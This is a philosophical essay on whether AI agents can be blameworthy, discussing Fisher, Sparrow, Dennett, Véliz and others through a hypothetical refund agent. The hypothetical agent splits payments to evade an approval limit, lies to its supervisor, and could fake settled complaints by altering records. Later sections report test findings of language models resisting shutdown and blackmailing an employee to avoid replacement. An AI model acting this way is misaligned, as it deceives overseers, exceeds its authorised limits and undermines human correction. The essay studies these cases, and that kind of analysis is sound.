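Fisher (2025), in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, holds that AI agents are not really moral agents and that nobody can truly hold them accountable, but that it is useful to speak and act as if people could. Children who pretend that the floor is lava jump from cushion to cushion, although they know it isn't. Similarly, "the refund agent is to blame" can be false while "according to the fiction, the refund agent is to blame" is true.

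Developers create the fiction by giving the agent a persona, goals and limits, much as a novelist invents a character. Unlike most characters, the agent is supposed to tell people the truth and carry out real tasks. Fisher compares the fiction to a historical drama, which uses invention to convey facts.

Treating accountability as a fiction is different from treating beliefs as useful fictions, since someone could hold that the refund agent really believes things but is accountable only in a fiction. Fisher, however, treats intention and motivation as fictional too. He argues that mental states cannot consist in behaviour because they cause it. This objection is stronger against defining beliefs as patterns of behaviour than against Dennett's view, which does not translate each belief into a list of things the believer would do.

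Fisher's fiction allows people to say directly that an agent broke a rule or did wrong. Companies and regulators can also specify within the fiction who has to answer for what. They may hold the agent responsible in some cases, and in others hold the developer, the company that deployed the agent or the user responsible instead.

Fisher gives the example of a psychiatrist who defers to an AI agent that recommends the wrong drug. If the psychiatrist and the patient both treat the agent as an oracle, it may be unclear who is responsible for the mistake. If they understand from the start that the agent is a "fictional provider of care", they are more likely to question its advice, and the psychiatrist and the health service can take responsibility for what it recommends.

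The fiction must not deceive anyone. An agent may not pose as a human, and developers may not use it to mislead people about how trustworthy the system is. If they do, Fisher holds the developers responsible. He is particularly concerned about vulnerable users. A grief bot, which imitates someone who has died, might help relatives mourn if they use it in a family ritual and know that they are not talking to the dead person. Their feelings towards the fictional character can still be real.

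A shop could apply this by calling its refund agent Robin and telling customers Robin is a character. Robin could apologise for a mistake and promise to be more careful, while the shop stated that its manager was responsible for every payment. The shop could not let customers think Robin was a member of staff, or use Robin's apology to avoid paying them.

Critics may doubt that customers would remember that this is a fiction. The lava game is easy to recognise as a game because the floor never burns anyone, but Robin moves real money. Fisher acknowledges that people become attached to chatbots, and that some grieving people should probably not use a grief bot at all. He replies that telling users clearly about the fiction is safer than leaving them to assume that the agent is real, and he wants laws and technical standards to state it too. This seems sensible, but he supports it with examples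 rather than experiments on whether such statements work.

It is also unclear how much the fiction adds. Fisher thinks it can provide someone to answer for a harm when no one otherwise would. But even if the fiction makes Robin responsible, a customer who has lost money still needs a real person or company to repay her. In the psychiatric case, the psychiatrist and the health service take responsibility, and they could do so without any fiction. The fiction may be useful mainly as a reminder that they need to.

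Fisher's view also implies that the sufficiency claim is literally false. It doesn't support the weaker claim a defender might accept, that being predictable from the intentional stance is enough to make an agent accountable within the fiction, because Fisher lets whoever writes the fiction decide who is accountable. Two shops could use identical refund agents, equally easy to predict, and one could write that Robin answers for split refunds while the other wrote that only the manager does.

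## Whether an accountable agent must have something to lose

A shop can declare that its refund agent answers for split refunds, but it is hard to see what the shop could then do to the agent that the agent would mind. Some philosophers think this rules out real accountability as well as the fictional kind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To hold an agent accountable is to expose it to a cost that it can care about.
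2. AI agents may feel nothing, and engineers can copy, reset and restore them, so they cannot care about any cost.
3. Therefore nobody can hold an AI agent accountable, however well the intentional stance predicts it.

The second step combines two separate questions, whether a robot can feel pain and whether it has a backup. A robot could feel pain and have a backup, or feel nothing and exist in only one copy. Philosophers who defend the argument differ over which question matters.

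### Punishment and suffering

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He reasoned that anyone who is morally responsible is a proper target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. To hold the weapon itself responsible, then, we must at least be able to imagine punishing it.

Sparrow considered several ways an army could punish a robot. If the robot earned wages to spend on its own projects, the army could dock them. It could also lock the robot up, send shocks through the sensors that detect damage, or destroy it. Sparrow accepted that an intelligent robot would probably have states that work like desires, and that people could frustrate them. But he assumed that nothing counts as punishment unless the wrongdoer suffers.

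The suffering also has to matter morally. Telling a victim's relative that the robot's gears need oil, or that it has missed its online chess, does not show that it has suffered enough. By Sparrow's further test, people who punish the machine and then learn it was innocent should feel that they have seriously wronged it and owe it compensation. Suppose the shop erases the refund agent's memory file as a penalty, then learns that faulty payment software split the refund. The engineers might restore the file for the sake of future customers, but few people would think they owed the agent anything.

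Sparrow did not think the capacity to suffer was enough to make an agent accountable. Child soldiers can suffer, but they are not proper objects of punishment, because they do not fully understand what they have done and so cannot connect the punishment with the crime. A machine that met all his conditions would be a person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk. He believed no machine would ever meet them, but he did not argue for this.

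The weak point is the step from blame to punishment. People blame others for many things that nobody should punish, such as sneering at a colleague's accent. Portmore observes in *Self-Blame, Non-Moral Blame, and Blame for the Non-Agential* that people can blame without passion and keep their blame to themselves. A clerk loses nothing when a supervisor privately blames him for a cruel remark. So the argument's first step is more plausible about punishment than about blame.

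*Punishing Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, argues that armies can get most of what they want from punishment without any suffering. The paper lists four functions of punishment. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off and rehabilitate it by retraining it. It could also deter a robot that felt nothing by threatening to frustrate its goals, even though deterrence in people works through unpleasant feelings such as shame and loneliness. Only retribution, which makes wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, would be impossible.

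For example, a commander could order a robot to clear a house of armed fighters and tell it that killing any unarmed person will carry a 90% chance of the mission being counted as a failure. Killing an unarmed person would then leave the robot with at most a 10% chance of success, so it would have reason to do so only if its chance were otherwise even lower. The shop could similarly warn the refund agent that a split refund would probably count as a failed task.

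Such incentives need careful design. Suppose the commander instead allows up to three civilian deaths in a house with four rooms and three civilians in each. A robot that clears the first three rooms without killing anyone could throw grenades into the last one and still succeed. A refund agent allowed three split refunds a month might use them all on the last day.

This is a good reply to the claim that sanctions cannot affect a machine without feelings, but it does not show that the machine deserves them. *Punishing Robots* concedes that retribution is impossible and argues that this matters little in war, where saving lives is more important. However, retribution is the function of punishment most closely tied to desert, so someone could accept the reply and still deny that a robot can be blameworthy.

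The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that incentives are not enough and that engineers should make military robots sensitive to moral considerations and responsive to human criticism and blame, though the robots would feel no pain. Such a robot would be a better candidate for accountability because of how it responded to reasons rather than because it had something to lose.

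### Promises from an invulnerable machine

In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), a magazine version of his late essay "What Can We Do?", Dennett put more weight on whether an agent can be copied than on whether it can feel. He had once challenged his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf rather than a human owner's. The robot would need to have, and deserve, legal status as a morally responsible agent.

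Dennett thought that robots, like Superman, are "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise". Prison would barely inconvenience an AI system unless engineers gave it a wanderlust that it could not switch off. Dismantling it would not kill it if someone kept its software and data. He asked readers to imagine people being backed up every week. Someone who died diving off a high bridge on Saturday could be restored on Sunday from Friday night's copy and enjoy watching a video of the dive.

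Penalties are only one reason to believe a promise. A dying woman may promise to tell her sister where she hid their mother's ring, and her sister may reasonably believe her because she has always been honest. Engineers could put copies of an AI agent in thousands of situations where they would gain by breaking a promise, and count how often they kept their promises. If they nearly always did, people would have good reason to rely on the agent, whether or not anyone could punish it.

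Having a backup also doesn't settle who deserves blame. Suppose someone secretly makes a perfect copy of a clerk on Friday, and the clerk robs the till on Saturday. The copy does not make the theft any less blameworthy. By the same reasoning, the shop could not make its AI refund agent blameworthy by deleting the agent's backups.

Dennett was less troubled by copying in his earlier essay on HAL. He pointed out that once someone had built one HAL, the computer industry could duplicate it by the thousand, yet he still thought HAL might be responsible for its killings. Perhaps he had changed his mind by 2019, or he may have meant only that a contract needs a penalty the other party can enforce. That would be a sensible reason to refuse an AI agent the legal power to sign contracts, but it would not excuse the agent for lying to its supervisor.

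### Feeling and moral understanding

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that accountability requires sentience, meaning at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity, insult people and cry exactly as humans do, but they never feel guilt, empathy or pain. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform.

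Véliz argues that something that cannot feel cannot value anything, and that something that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, so it cannot be accountable. If a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and it moves, Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks an AI system that feels nothing can have values at most as items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. Locking it in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom punishes only someone who values it.

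Véliz also expects machines without feelings to make moral mistakes. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer, and the machine would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but new cases would keep coming up. This problem applies more to rules that people write by hand than to language models, which learn from examples. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. People now often change what an AI agent does by giving it reasons, though philosophers disagree about whether it responds to them as reasons.

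Véliz's main argument does not depend on such mistakes, because moral zombies behave just as people do. An observer taking the intentional stance would predict the behavior of a woman and her zombie double equally well but, according to Véliz, could properly blame only the woman. If Véliz is right, successfully predicting an agent's behavior can never be enough to make that agent accountable.

Whether AI agents lack feelings is also uncertain. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient. *AI and Consciousness* reports that many leading experts see a substantial chance of conscious AI in the near future. Others, including Ned Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think it is far off, if it is possible at all.

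Dennett's essay on HAL contains an early reply to views like Véliz's. Criminal law often requires *mens rea*, Latin for a guilty mind, which can consist of a culpable purpose or belief. Dennett pointed out that the law requires no capacity for guilt, remorse or other emotions, and that a murderer's coldness does not excuse him. Spock, the *Star Trek* officer known for his lack of emotion, could have a guilty mind because he has purposes and beliefs.

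The example works well against Himma, who ties praise and censure to feelings like pride and shame. It works less well against Véliz, because someone without emotions may still have experiences, and therefore something to lose. A cold-blooded murderer gets hungry and would rather not go to prison, and Spock presumably feels pain when someone hits him.

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defends the stronger claim that a moral agent need not have any experiences. An agent could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do, without knowing how pain feels. Similarly, people can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, though they cannot imagine what an octopus feels. Semler describes a zombie that harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. It seems odd to excuse the zombie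 just because it does not know what being harmed feels like.

Véliz can accept much of this. She allows that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour. She thinks it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, and everyone who worries about octopuses has that. So Semler's examples show that people can do without any one specific experience, but not that an agent could do without any experience of pleasure or pain at all. Semler admits that this part of the argument is speculative and challenges the other side to explain what a little experience of pain would add.

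Having something to lose might make an agent care about others. An agent might know that pain is bad for other people and still be indifferent to it. Semler replies that an agent without consciousness could still want others to be well off. It might be less selfish than a person, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires. Semler uses "desire" to mean a state that works with beliefs to produce action, and Véliz would say that having such a state is not yet caring. Behaviour cannot settle this disagreement, since an agent without consciousness could help people as reliably as a conscious one.

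Semler does require access consciousness, which means that an agent can use information in memory and reasoning. If the refund agent learns from one conversation that split refunds reduce the shop assistant's wages, an observer can test whether it uses that information to plan its next step. The observer can't test in the same way whether the agent feels anything.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also allow that a machine without consciousness could be a limited kind of moral agent. They think only conscious beings have moral status, so such a machine could have duties towards people without people having duties towards it. Sparrow, by contrast, thought a machine could not be responsible without having moral claims on us.

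Formosa and colleagues deny that existing AI systems are agents even in the basic sense, because the systems get their goals from programming and training and cannot adapt to new contexts. The claim about adaptation fits recent AI agents poorly, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face improvised when their tasks proved impossible. Formosa and colleagues contrast AI systems with a bacterium, which continually adjusts itself to stay alive. But nobody would blame a bacterium for an infection, even though it has a great deal to lose.

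### Companies, clubs and caring

People blame companies and courts fine them, although a company feels nothing beyond what its members feel. List argues that a well-organised company can meet the conditions for responsibility. If so, an accountable agent does not need feelings of its own.

Semler notes an obvious rejoinder that a company is not conscious but contains conscious people. When a court fines a bank, the bank's managers may worry about their jobs, and that worry helps change how the bank behaves. The refund agent has no members whose worry could change its behavior.

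The rejoinder explains why fines work better than it explains why the bank is to blame. Suppose a bank cheated its customers forty years ago, and all its employees and shareholders have changed since. Those customers might still say the bank wronged them, though nobody who would feel a fine took part in the fraud. But they might only mean that the bank has inherited a debt, which is a matter of liability rather than blame. Semler avoids this problem by not relying on companies.

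*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, compares companies with volunteer clubs to explain what it means for a system to have "skin in the game". It builds on a suggestion in Dennett's 2017 work that genuine minds consist of parts that have simpler forms of caring. A company still pursues profit when it replaces an employee, but a club's aims come from what its members want, so they shift as members join or leave. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that minds are more like clubs, and that language models may know a great deal but, like the Go program AlphaGo, not really care about anything.

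A goal like the company's is also easier to fake. Someone could fake a profit by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but to fake meeting the club's goal, they would have to fool every member. The refund agent seems more like the company. If its goal is to have every complaint marked as settled, it could do that by changing the records without helping any customers.

If Dennett's later suggestion is correct, premise 1 of the original argument needs revising, because a system could be reliably predictable from the intentional stance and still lack a genuine mind. The suggestion is less helpful about blame. A dog is made of living parts and cares about food, but it is not accountable for stealing it. People do blame companies, even though companies lack this kind of caring.

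### Models that resist shutdown

According to *Desire homuncularism*, a system that really had something to lose would be more likely to fight for its goals, while an indifferent one would be easier to shut down. Since 2025, researchers have reported that in tests, some language models interfere with attempts to shut them down. In invented office scenarios, some have blackmailed an employee to stop the company from replacing them. This behavior may make the models seem to have something to lose.

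A simpler explanation is that any task gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that AI systems would therefore develop "basic drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. Véliz thinks the word "drive" is misleading, because it suggests a felt pull like hunger. Protecting itself may help a system finish its task even if the system does not mind what happens to it.

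The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation, because agents that thought they could no longer pass were more willing to risk ending their own runs. Most people, by contrast, still care whether they live after they fail an exam.

An engineer could test whether the refund agent has a stake beyond its task by telling it that another copy would take over its notes and settle the complaint. If it stopped resisting shutdown, it had probably been protecting the task. If it kept resisting, it might prefer to continue for its own sake, but it might also be imitating stories about machines that fear death, or treating the test as fiction. Its behaviour would not show in any of these cases that shutdown felt bad.

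These findings suggest that some AI agents have a stake in the minimal sense that deterrence requires, because they act to avoid certain outcomes. This weakens the claim that no penalty could influence them, but Sparrow and Véliz have a different kind of stake in mind.

It would also be strange if blame depended on an agent's wish to keep running. Suppose two refund agents each split a payment in the same way and tell the same lie, but developers have trained one to accept shutdown calmly. That training makes the agent safer, but it is hard to see how it could make the agent less to blame for the lie.

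### Wrongdoers beyond punishment

Imagine a clerk who steals from the till for months and dies before anyone notices. Nobody can now fine, shame or dismiss him. His colleagues may still blame him, and his death doesn't excuse the thefts the way ignorance might have. According to *Posthumous 'punishment'*, the intuition that people should still blame the dead is widely shared.

Some cases of blaming the dead are not good evidence that the dead are blameworthy. Jefferson (2026) contrasts a wife who blames her dead husband with students who condemn the racism of the philosopher David Hume. Blame like the wife's can express a wish to communicate with the wrongdoer, while the students may want to show other living people what they stand for. If so, they are not really concerned with Hume's personal culpability. The clerk's colleagues, however, seem to care whether he was culpable. They would withdraw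 their blame if they learned that someone else had taken the money, even if blaming him had taught the other staff a useful lesson.

The case is a problem for anyone who defines blame as an attempt to communicate with a wrongdoer or improve him, because, as Jefferson points out, this definition makes it impossible to blame the dead. A defender could reply that the clerk's colleagues judge him blameworthy without actually blaming him. But that judgment is enough for the objection, because it means he can deserve blame when he can no longer lose anything.

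Perhaps the dead do have something to lose. *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness* holds that to be blameworthy is to deserve harm, and that people can harm the dead because some of a person's interests outlive her. For instance, the clerk's colleagues might damage his reputation. But Heathwood's impression, in *Posthumous Harm* (2026), is that most people are inclined to deny that events after someone's death can harm her.

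Even if those people are mistaken, that does not save the argument against AI agents. The dead feel nothing, so someone who counts damage to their interests as a loss accepts that a loss need not be felt. She then needs another reason to say that an AI agent loses nothing when people frustrate its goals. She could argue that the clerk's interests come from a life in which he cared about things, and that the agent has never had such a life.

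A better defence of the argument is that the clerk had plenty to lose when he stole, even though he has nothing to lose now. But we can change the example so that the person has nothing to lose when he acts. A patient with an hour to live has no family, does not believe in an afterlife and does not care what people will say about him. For his own amusement, he falsely tells a nurse that her son has been hurt in a car crash. He knows nobody will have time to punish him, but he is still to blame for his cruelty.

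This suggests that an agent can be blameworthy even if it is not vulnerable to sanctions, though punishing it would not be useful. The refund agent's conduct would not be excused merely because its run ended, or an engineer restored an earlier copy, before the supervisor discovered the split payment.

The example doesn't refute Véliz's argument, because the patient knows what fear and grief are like. He understands what he is doing to the nurse, and Véliz thinks something that had never felt anything could not. But her argument is then about what a wrongdoer must be able to understand, so it would apply equally to a machine that nobody could copy or repair.

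## Whether blameworthiness can depend on the interpreter

Someone playing against a chess computer may have to ask what it is trying to do, while its programmer can work out the move from the code. The intentional stance is useful to the player and not to the programmer. If an agent's accountability depended on how useful the stance was, whether it was to blame might depend on who was watching. The objection runs as follows:

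1. How useful the intentional stance is depends on what an observer knows and wants to find out.
2. Whether an agent is to blame does not depend on what an observer knows or wants.
3. Therefore the usefulness of the stance cannot settle whether an agent is to blame.

Dennett left himself open to this objection in 1976, when he wrote that a chess computer is an intentional system because it "succumbs to a certain stance", not because of any intrinsic features.

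A defender could answer that an agent qualifies if at least one observer finds it useful to take the stance toward it. But then a sufficiently ignorant observer could make almost anything qualify. If the defender instead requires every observer to find the stance useful, nobody qualifies, because an observer who knew enough physics would not need it even for human beings. The defender therefore needs either a reason to prefer one observer's verdict or a standard that doesn't depend on any actual observer.

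### A supervisor and a developer

The supervisor who works with the refund agent sees only the customers' requests, the payments and the agent's messages. She can predict which payments it will split only by supposing that it wants to settle complaints quickly and avoid waiting for approval. A developer at the company that built the agent can look inside the model, where he has found a number that changes during a conversation. Whenever this number passes 0.7, the agent splits the payment and later denies doing so. He can predict the same payments and lies without mentioning a goal or a belief.

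If an agent were accountable only to observers who needed the intentional stance, the refund agent would be to blame from the supervisor's point of view but not from the developer's. That can't be right, since they are talking about the same payment and the same lie. Better tools could also remove guilt. An agent that split a refund on Monday would stop being to blame on Tuesday, when the developer got his tool working, although what it did on Monday had not changed.

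People do not excuse one another just because their actions can be predicted from their brains. A clerk whose manager can foresee his thefts would be no less to blame if a neuroscientist foresaw them from brain scans. His colleagues might excuse him if the scans revealed a tumour that had destroyed his self-control, but the excuse would be the tumour, which he had before anyone scanned him.

If the developer's number rises when the limit would block a payment, and falls when the supervisor waives the limit or when the agent learns that auditors are checking for split payments, the developer has probably found part of the mechanism by which the agent pursues its goal. List points out that a correct description of a system's algorithms does not make a description of its goals wrong, just as people can explain a vote by the voter's preferences even though neurons were firing at the time.

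Now suppose that the number rises whenever a customer writes "urgent", and that customers with large claims usually write it. The agent would then also split an urgent $90 refund, which the goal of avoiding a $200 limit does not explain. The developer has found that the supervisor was wrong about the agent. His tool did not change whether the agent was guilty, just as a DNA test that clears a suspect does not change what the suspect did. The supervisor could have found the same thing without the tool by checking how the agent handled small urgent refunds.

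*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a stricter test. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food identifies what they have in common. The refund agent would pass a similar test if it evaded the limit by splitting payments, issuing vouchers and inventing second orders, and these acts shared no single mechanism.

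This seems too strict a condition for blame. If neuroscientists found one small group of cells behind all of a clerk's dishonest schemes, he would be no less dishonest. A single mechanism gives us reason to doubt that the agent has the goal when it also produces acts that the goal does not explain, as the response to "urgent" does.

### The Martians and the telephone call

Dennett raised this objection himself in *True Believers*, asking whether it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He acknowledged that his earlier writing had sometimes suggested that belief depends on the observer in this way, and he set out to discourage that reading.

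Dennett imagined Martian physicists who are cleverer observers than humans and can predict a stockbroker's movements without ascribing any beliefs to him. In a prediction contest, one of them and a human both listen to Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, then tells him to buy wine on the way and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people, one of them with a bottle.

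The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate an enormous number of physical events. These include the car slowing down at a junction five miles away, where it would otherwise have hit another vehicle. The human knows about almost none of these events, so her success looks like magic to him.

As in the stockbroker example, the Martian has missed a pattern. The husband would probably still have arrived with the wine if he had taken another road or found the first shop closed. Someone who knows what he wants can see this, while the Martian would have to calculate each case separately.

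Dennett noticed a flaw in his story. A Martian who competes against a human already treats her as having beliefs and wanting to win, so he could hardly miss the same pattern in other humans. Similarly, the developer takes the intentional stance toward his colleagues every day, and he can take it toward the refund agent too. His better tools give him another way to predict the agent, but he can still predict it the way the supervisor does.

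### Measuring whether a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore be real even if some observers overlook it. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots can always be described by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form black and white bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the full list.

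The same measure can be applied to the refund agent. Suppose the supervisor and the developer want to tell a colleague which of 1,000 refunds the agent split. The colleague already has the details of every request. They could send a yes or no for each one, which takes 1,000 bits, or they could send a rule and a list of its exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the requests, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, so each exception costs 10 bits. With invented lengths for the rules, the totals might be:

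| Description | Rule | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for every request | None | None | 1,000 bits |
| "It wants to avoid the approval limit" | 100 bits | 50 × 10 bits | 600 bits |
| The developer's mechanism | 500 bits | 5 × 10 bits | 550 bits |
| "It splits refunds on odd dates" | 100 bits | 500 × 10 bits | 5,100 bits |

The descriptions in terms of a goal and a mechanism are both shorter than the full list, so both pick out real patterns. The rule about dates does not. (The Bayesian comparison of agents and devices also weighs rival descriptions, but it asks which one is more probable, while Dennett's definition lets several be real at once.)

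The developer's description is slightly shorter, but this does not make the supervisor's pattern an illusion. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but must calculate much more. If Brown claims that his pattern is more real, Jones can reply that he is getting just as rich, which he could not do by betting on an illusion.

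Dennett also discussed the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to one simple rule about how many of their neighbours are on. Anyone who applies the rule can predict every later state with certainty. In principle, someone could arrange a vast number of cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who realised this could predict what the computer would do by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The intentional stance would therefore be useful even to an observer who knew everything about the cells.

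Dennett's definition of a real pattern is easy to meet. Geometry Matters describes a test in which six 65 KB images, each noisier than the last, compressed to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB. By that definition, even the image that shrank only to 58 KB contains a real pattern. Likewise, the goal of avoiding the limit could be a real pattern in the refund agent's decisions and still be a poor guide to most of them.

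Others doubt that compression can justify treating patterns as real, as Dennett wanted. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists undermines this traditional justification. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, finds the notion of a pattern too weak and indeterminate, and complains that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the intentional level relates to the physical one. Engel's complaint matters for blame because the supervisor needs to know whether the agent's goal led it to lie. She could not learn that from a goal that is only a convenient summary of what the agent did.

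Dennett gave part of an answer in a footnote. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the colour of the lettering matters less than changing what readers take it to mean. He thought that predictive patterns of this kind have causal power, which experimenters can test in the usual way. The developer could state the refund limit in German, in capital letters or in a table, and check whether the agent's decisions change only when the meaning does. If they do, that would be good evidence that the content of the instruction matters, though the developer would still have to show that the agent was trying to get round the instruction.

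### Two good interpretations of one lie

If several patterns can be real at once, two people who both take the intentional stance may disagree about what an agent wanted. *Real Patterns* gives an example in which Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They ascribe much the same beliefs and desires to her, and both predict her behavior well, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not.

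Dennett denied that her suicide would show that Brown understood her better. Brown has made mistakes too, such as being wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster, and has treated them as noise. Jones may treat his own mistakes the same way. If neither can find a pattern in his own mistakes that would improve his interpretation, there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

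Suppose two auditors study 200 of the refund agent's decisions. The lenient auditor thinks that it wants to help customers and believes that the limit applies to each payment separately. The strict auditor thinks that it knows the limit covers the whole order and wants to get round it. Their predictions turn out like this:

| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Both auditors right | 170 |
| Only the lenient auditor right | 10 |
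| Only the strict auditor right | 10 |
| Both auditors wrong | 10 |

Each auditor correctly predicts 180 of the 200 decisions. The agent's false reply to the supervisor is one of the ten that only the strict auditor predicted. The lenient auditor calls it a random error, since language models sometimes make false statements about what they have done. The strict auditor has to dismiss other evidence, such as the times the agent split a payment and told the supervisor without being asked. The auditors therefore disagree about whether the agent is a liar or only unreliable.

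More tests would usually show which interpretation is better. For example, the auditors could tell the agent plainly that the limit covers the whole order and see what it does next. Dennett agreed that evidence can refute an interpretation. Someone who insists that Ella did not believe the gun was loaded may end up claiming that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. But Dennett thought two interpretations could remain equally good in the long run, and that the choice between them would then be "up to the observer".

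In *True Believers*, Dennett had called this problem practically negligible for human beings because more complex systems leave less room for rival interpretations. A thermostat's "belief" could just as well be about the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, depending on what someone connects it to. If engineers gave it eyes, ears and some knowledge of geography, and let it buy its own fuel, fewer interpretations would fit. The refund agent has many more connections to the world than a thermostat but far fewer than a clerk, and observers know less about its basic desires than about a clerk's. Lasting ties between rival interpretations therefore seem more likely for the agent.

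An observer may choose a predictive model because it is convenient, but convenience is a bad reason to find an agent guilty. The agent's developers would benefit from the lenient interpretation, and a shop that wanted its money back from them might prefer the strict one.

If the two interpretations remain tied after every test, the fairest policy is probably to blame the agent only for faults it has on both. It gave the supervisor false information on both, so a defender might call it careless but could not call it a liar. Similarly, a court that cannot establish intent may convict someone of a lesser offence. The court lacks evidence, whereas Dennett's tie would remain even with all the evidence. But calling the agent a liar would be unjustified whether or not the tie came from missing evidence.

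### A better interpreter or better evidence

Davidson thought such ties were harmless. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without making temperature less real. If he was right, the auditors would be describing the same state of mind in different terms, and could not really disagree about guilt. Dennett thought the analogy was flawed, because rival interpreters can make different predictions about what someone will do.

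Davidson also gave interpretivists a way to discount the ignorance of actual observers. Byrne quotes his claim that what "a fully informed interpreter could know" about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. In Byrne's statement of the general view, someone believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information would be disposed to ascribe that belief to her. The interpreter cannot start out knowing what the person believes, or the definition would be empty. On this view, the supervisor and the developer are both imperfect substitutes for the same ideal interpreter, so neither one's judgment is decisive.

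The verdict then depends on what the ideal interpreter knows and how she reasons. According to Byrne, Dennett's interpreter interprets people as we all do, but with perfect concentration, as if she could study film of them from every angle. Davidson's starts like a scientist in a strange land, with evidence such as someone saying "es regnet" when it was raining. Neither needs to look inside anyone's head, so their evidence would not include the developer's number.

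Davidson's interpreter might not find any beliefs in the refund agent. Strasser and Wilby explain in *The AI-Stance* that he thought beliefs could exist only as part of a large, coherent set. For example, someone cannot intend to pour a cup of coffee without understanding what pouring is and that coffee is a liquid. If the agent's apparent beliefs became incoherent whenever a customer changed the subject, it might fail this standard even if the supervisor could predict its payments. Strasser and Wilby think the standard is too high because it makes it hard to see how infants could gradually acquire beliefs.

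Even an ideal interpreter might side with neither auditor. Byrne says that when the facts leave open what someone believes, the interpreter should judge that what they believe is indeterminate.

List avoids the problem of choosing an interpreter by treating successful explanation as evidence of agency. He compares this with gravity, which physicists have evidence for because assuming it explains a great deal, but which does not consist in their explanations. On this view, the supervisor and the developer have different evidence about the same agent. A new tool could change what they ought to believe about Monday's refund, but not whether the agent was to blame for it.

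List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations or rankings of how things should be. If the refund agent has such states, the developer could look for one that represents what the limit covers, change only that state, and see whether the agent's payments change systematically. He might even break the auditors' tie by finding out whether the agent represented the limit as covering each payment or the whole order.

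This is the most convincing reply to the objection about observers, but it means giving up premise 1 of the original argument. If predictability is only evidence of beliefs, a system can be reliably predictable without having any. A system can pass List's test for free will by being too complex to explain in other terms in practice, so whether it passes depends on the tools available. On his realist view, the test should therefore be taken to show when people are justified in ascribing free will, not when a system has it.

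### A separate stance towards AI

Strasser and Wilby propose adding an "AI-stance" between the design stance and the intentional stance. They think we credit some artificial systems with too little if we take the design stance, because these systems follow rational patterns within their domain, and with too much if we take the intentional stance. Some philosophers think the intentional stance implies full moral agency, although Dennett did not.

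Someone who takes the AI-stance treats a system as fully rational about means but not rational at all about ends. On this view, the system can work out how to reach a goal, perhaps better than any human, but it cannot compare, evaluate or reconsider its goals. The refund agent fits this description if it can find clever ways to settle complaints quickly but never considers whether speed is worth an assistant's wages.

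Strasser and Wilby hope that the AI-stance will let people assign some moral responsibility to machines within a limited domain, without treating them as full moral agents. They suggest, for instance, that a person working with a machine might deserve a smaller share of responsibility if she could not foresee what it would do or react quickly enough to stop it. This is sensible as a point about the person, but it does not follow that the machine deserves the rest of the responsibility.

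They also thought that evaluating goals would require artificial general intelligence, which they considered unlikely to arrive soon. That assumption is less safe now.

Adding another stance does not answer the objection. Strasser and Wilby recommend the AI-stance only for people who interact with a system as a partner, and leave open whether it suits other cases. The supervisor works with the refund agent, so she might take the AI-stance and assign it some responsibility, while the developer, who only studies it, might take the design stance and assign it none. To settle their disagreement, they would have to find out whether the agent really is unable to evaluate its goals and then decide what follows for blame, and neither answer depends on which of them works with the agent.

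### Responsibility that depends on people's responses

Another way to resist the objection is to deny that blameworthiness is independent of observers. In *True Believers*, Dennett described a view that likens the question of whether someone has a belief to the question of whether he is immoral, or has style or talent. People tend to say that the answers to such questions depend on what you are interested in. Dennett rejected this view of belief, but he didn't discuss whether it was right about immorality.

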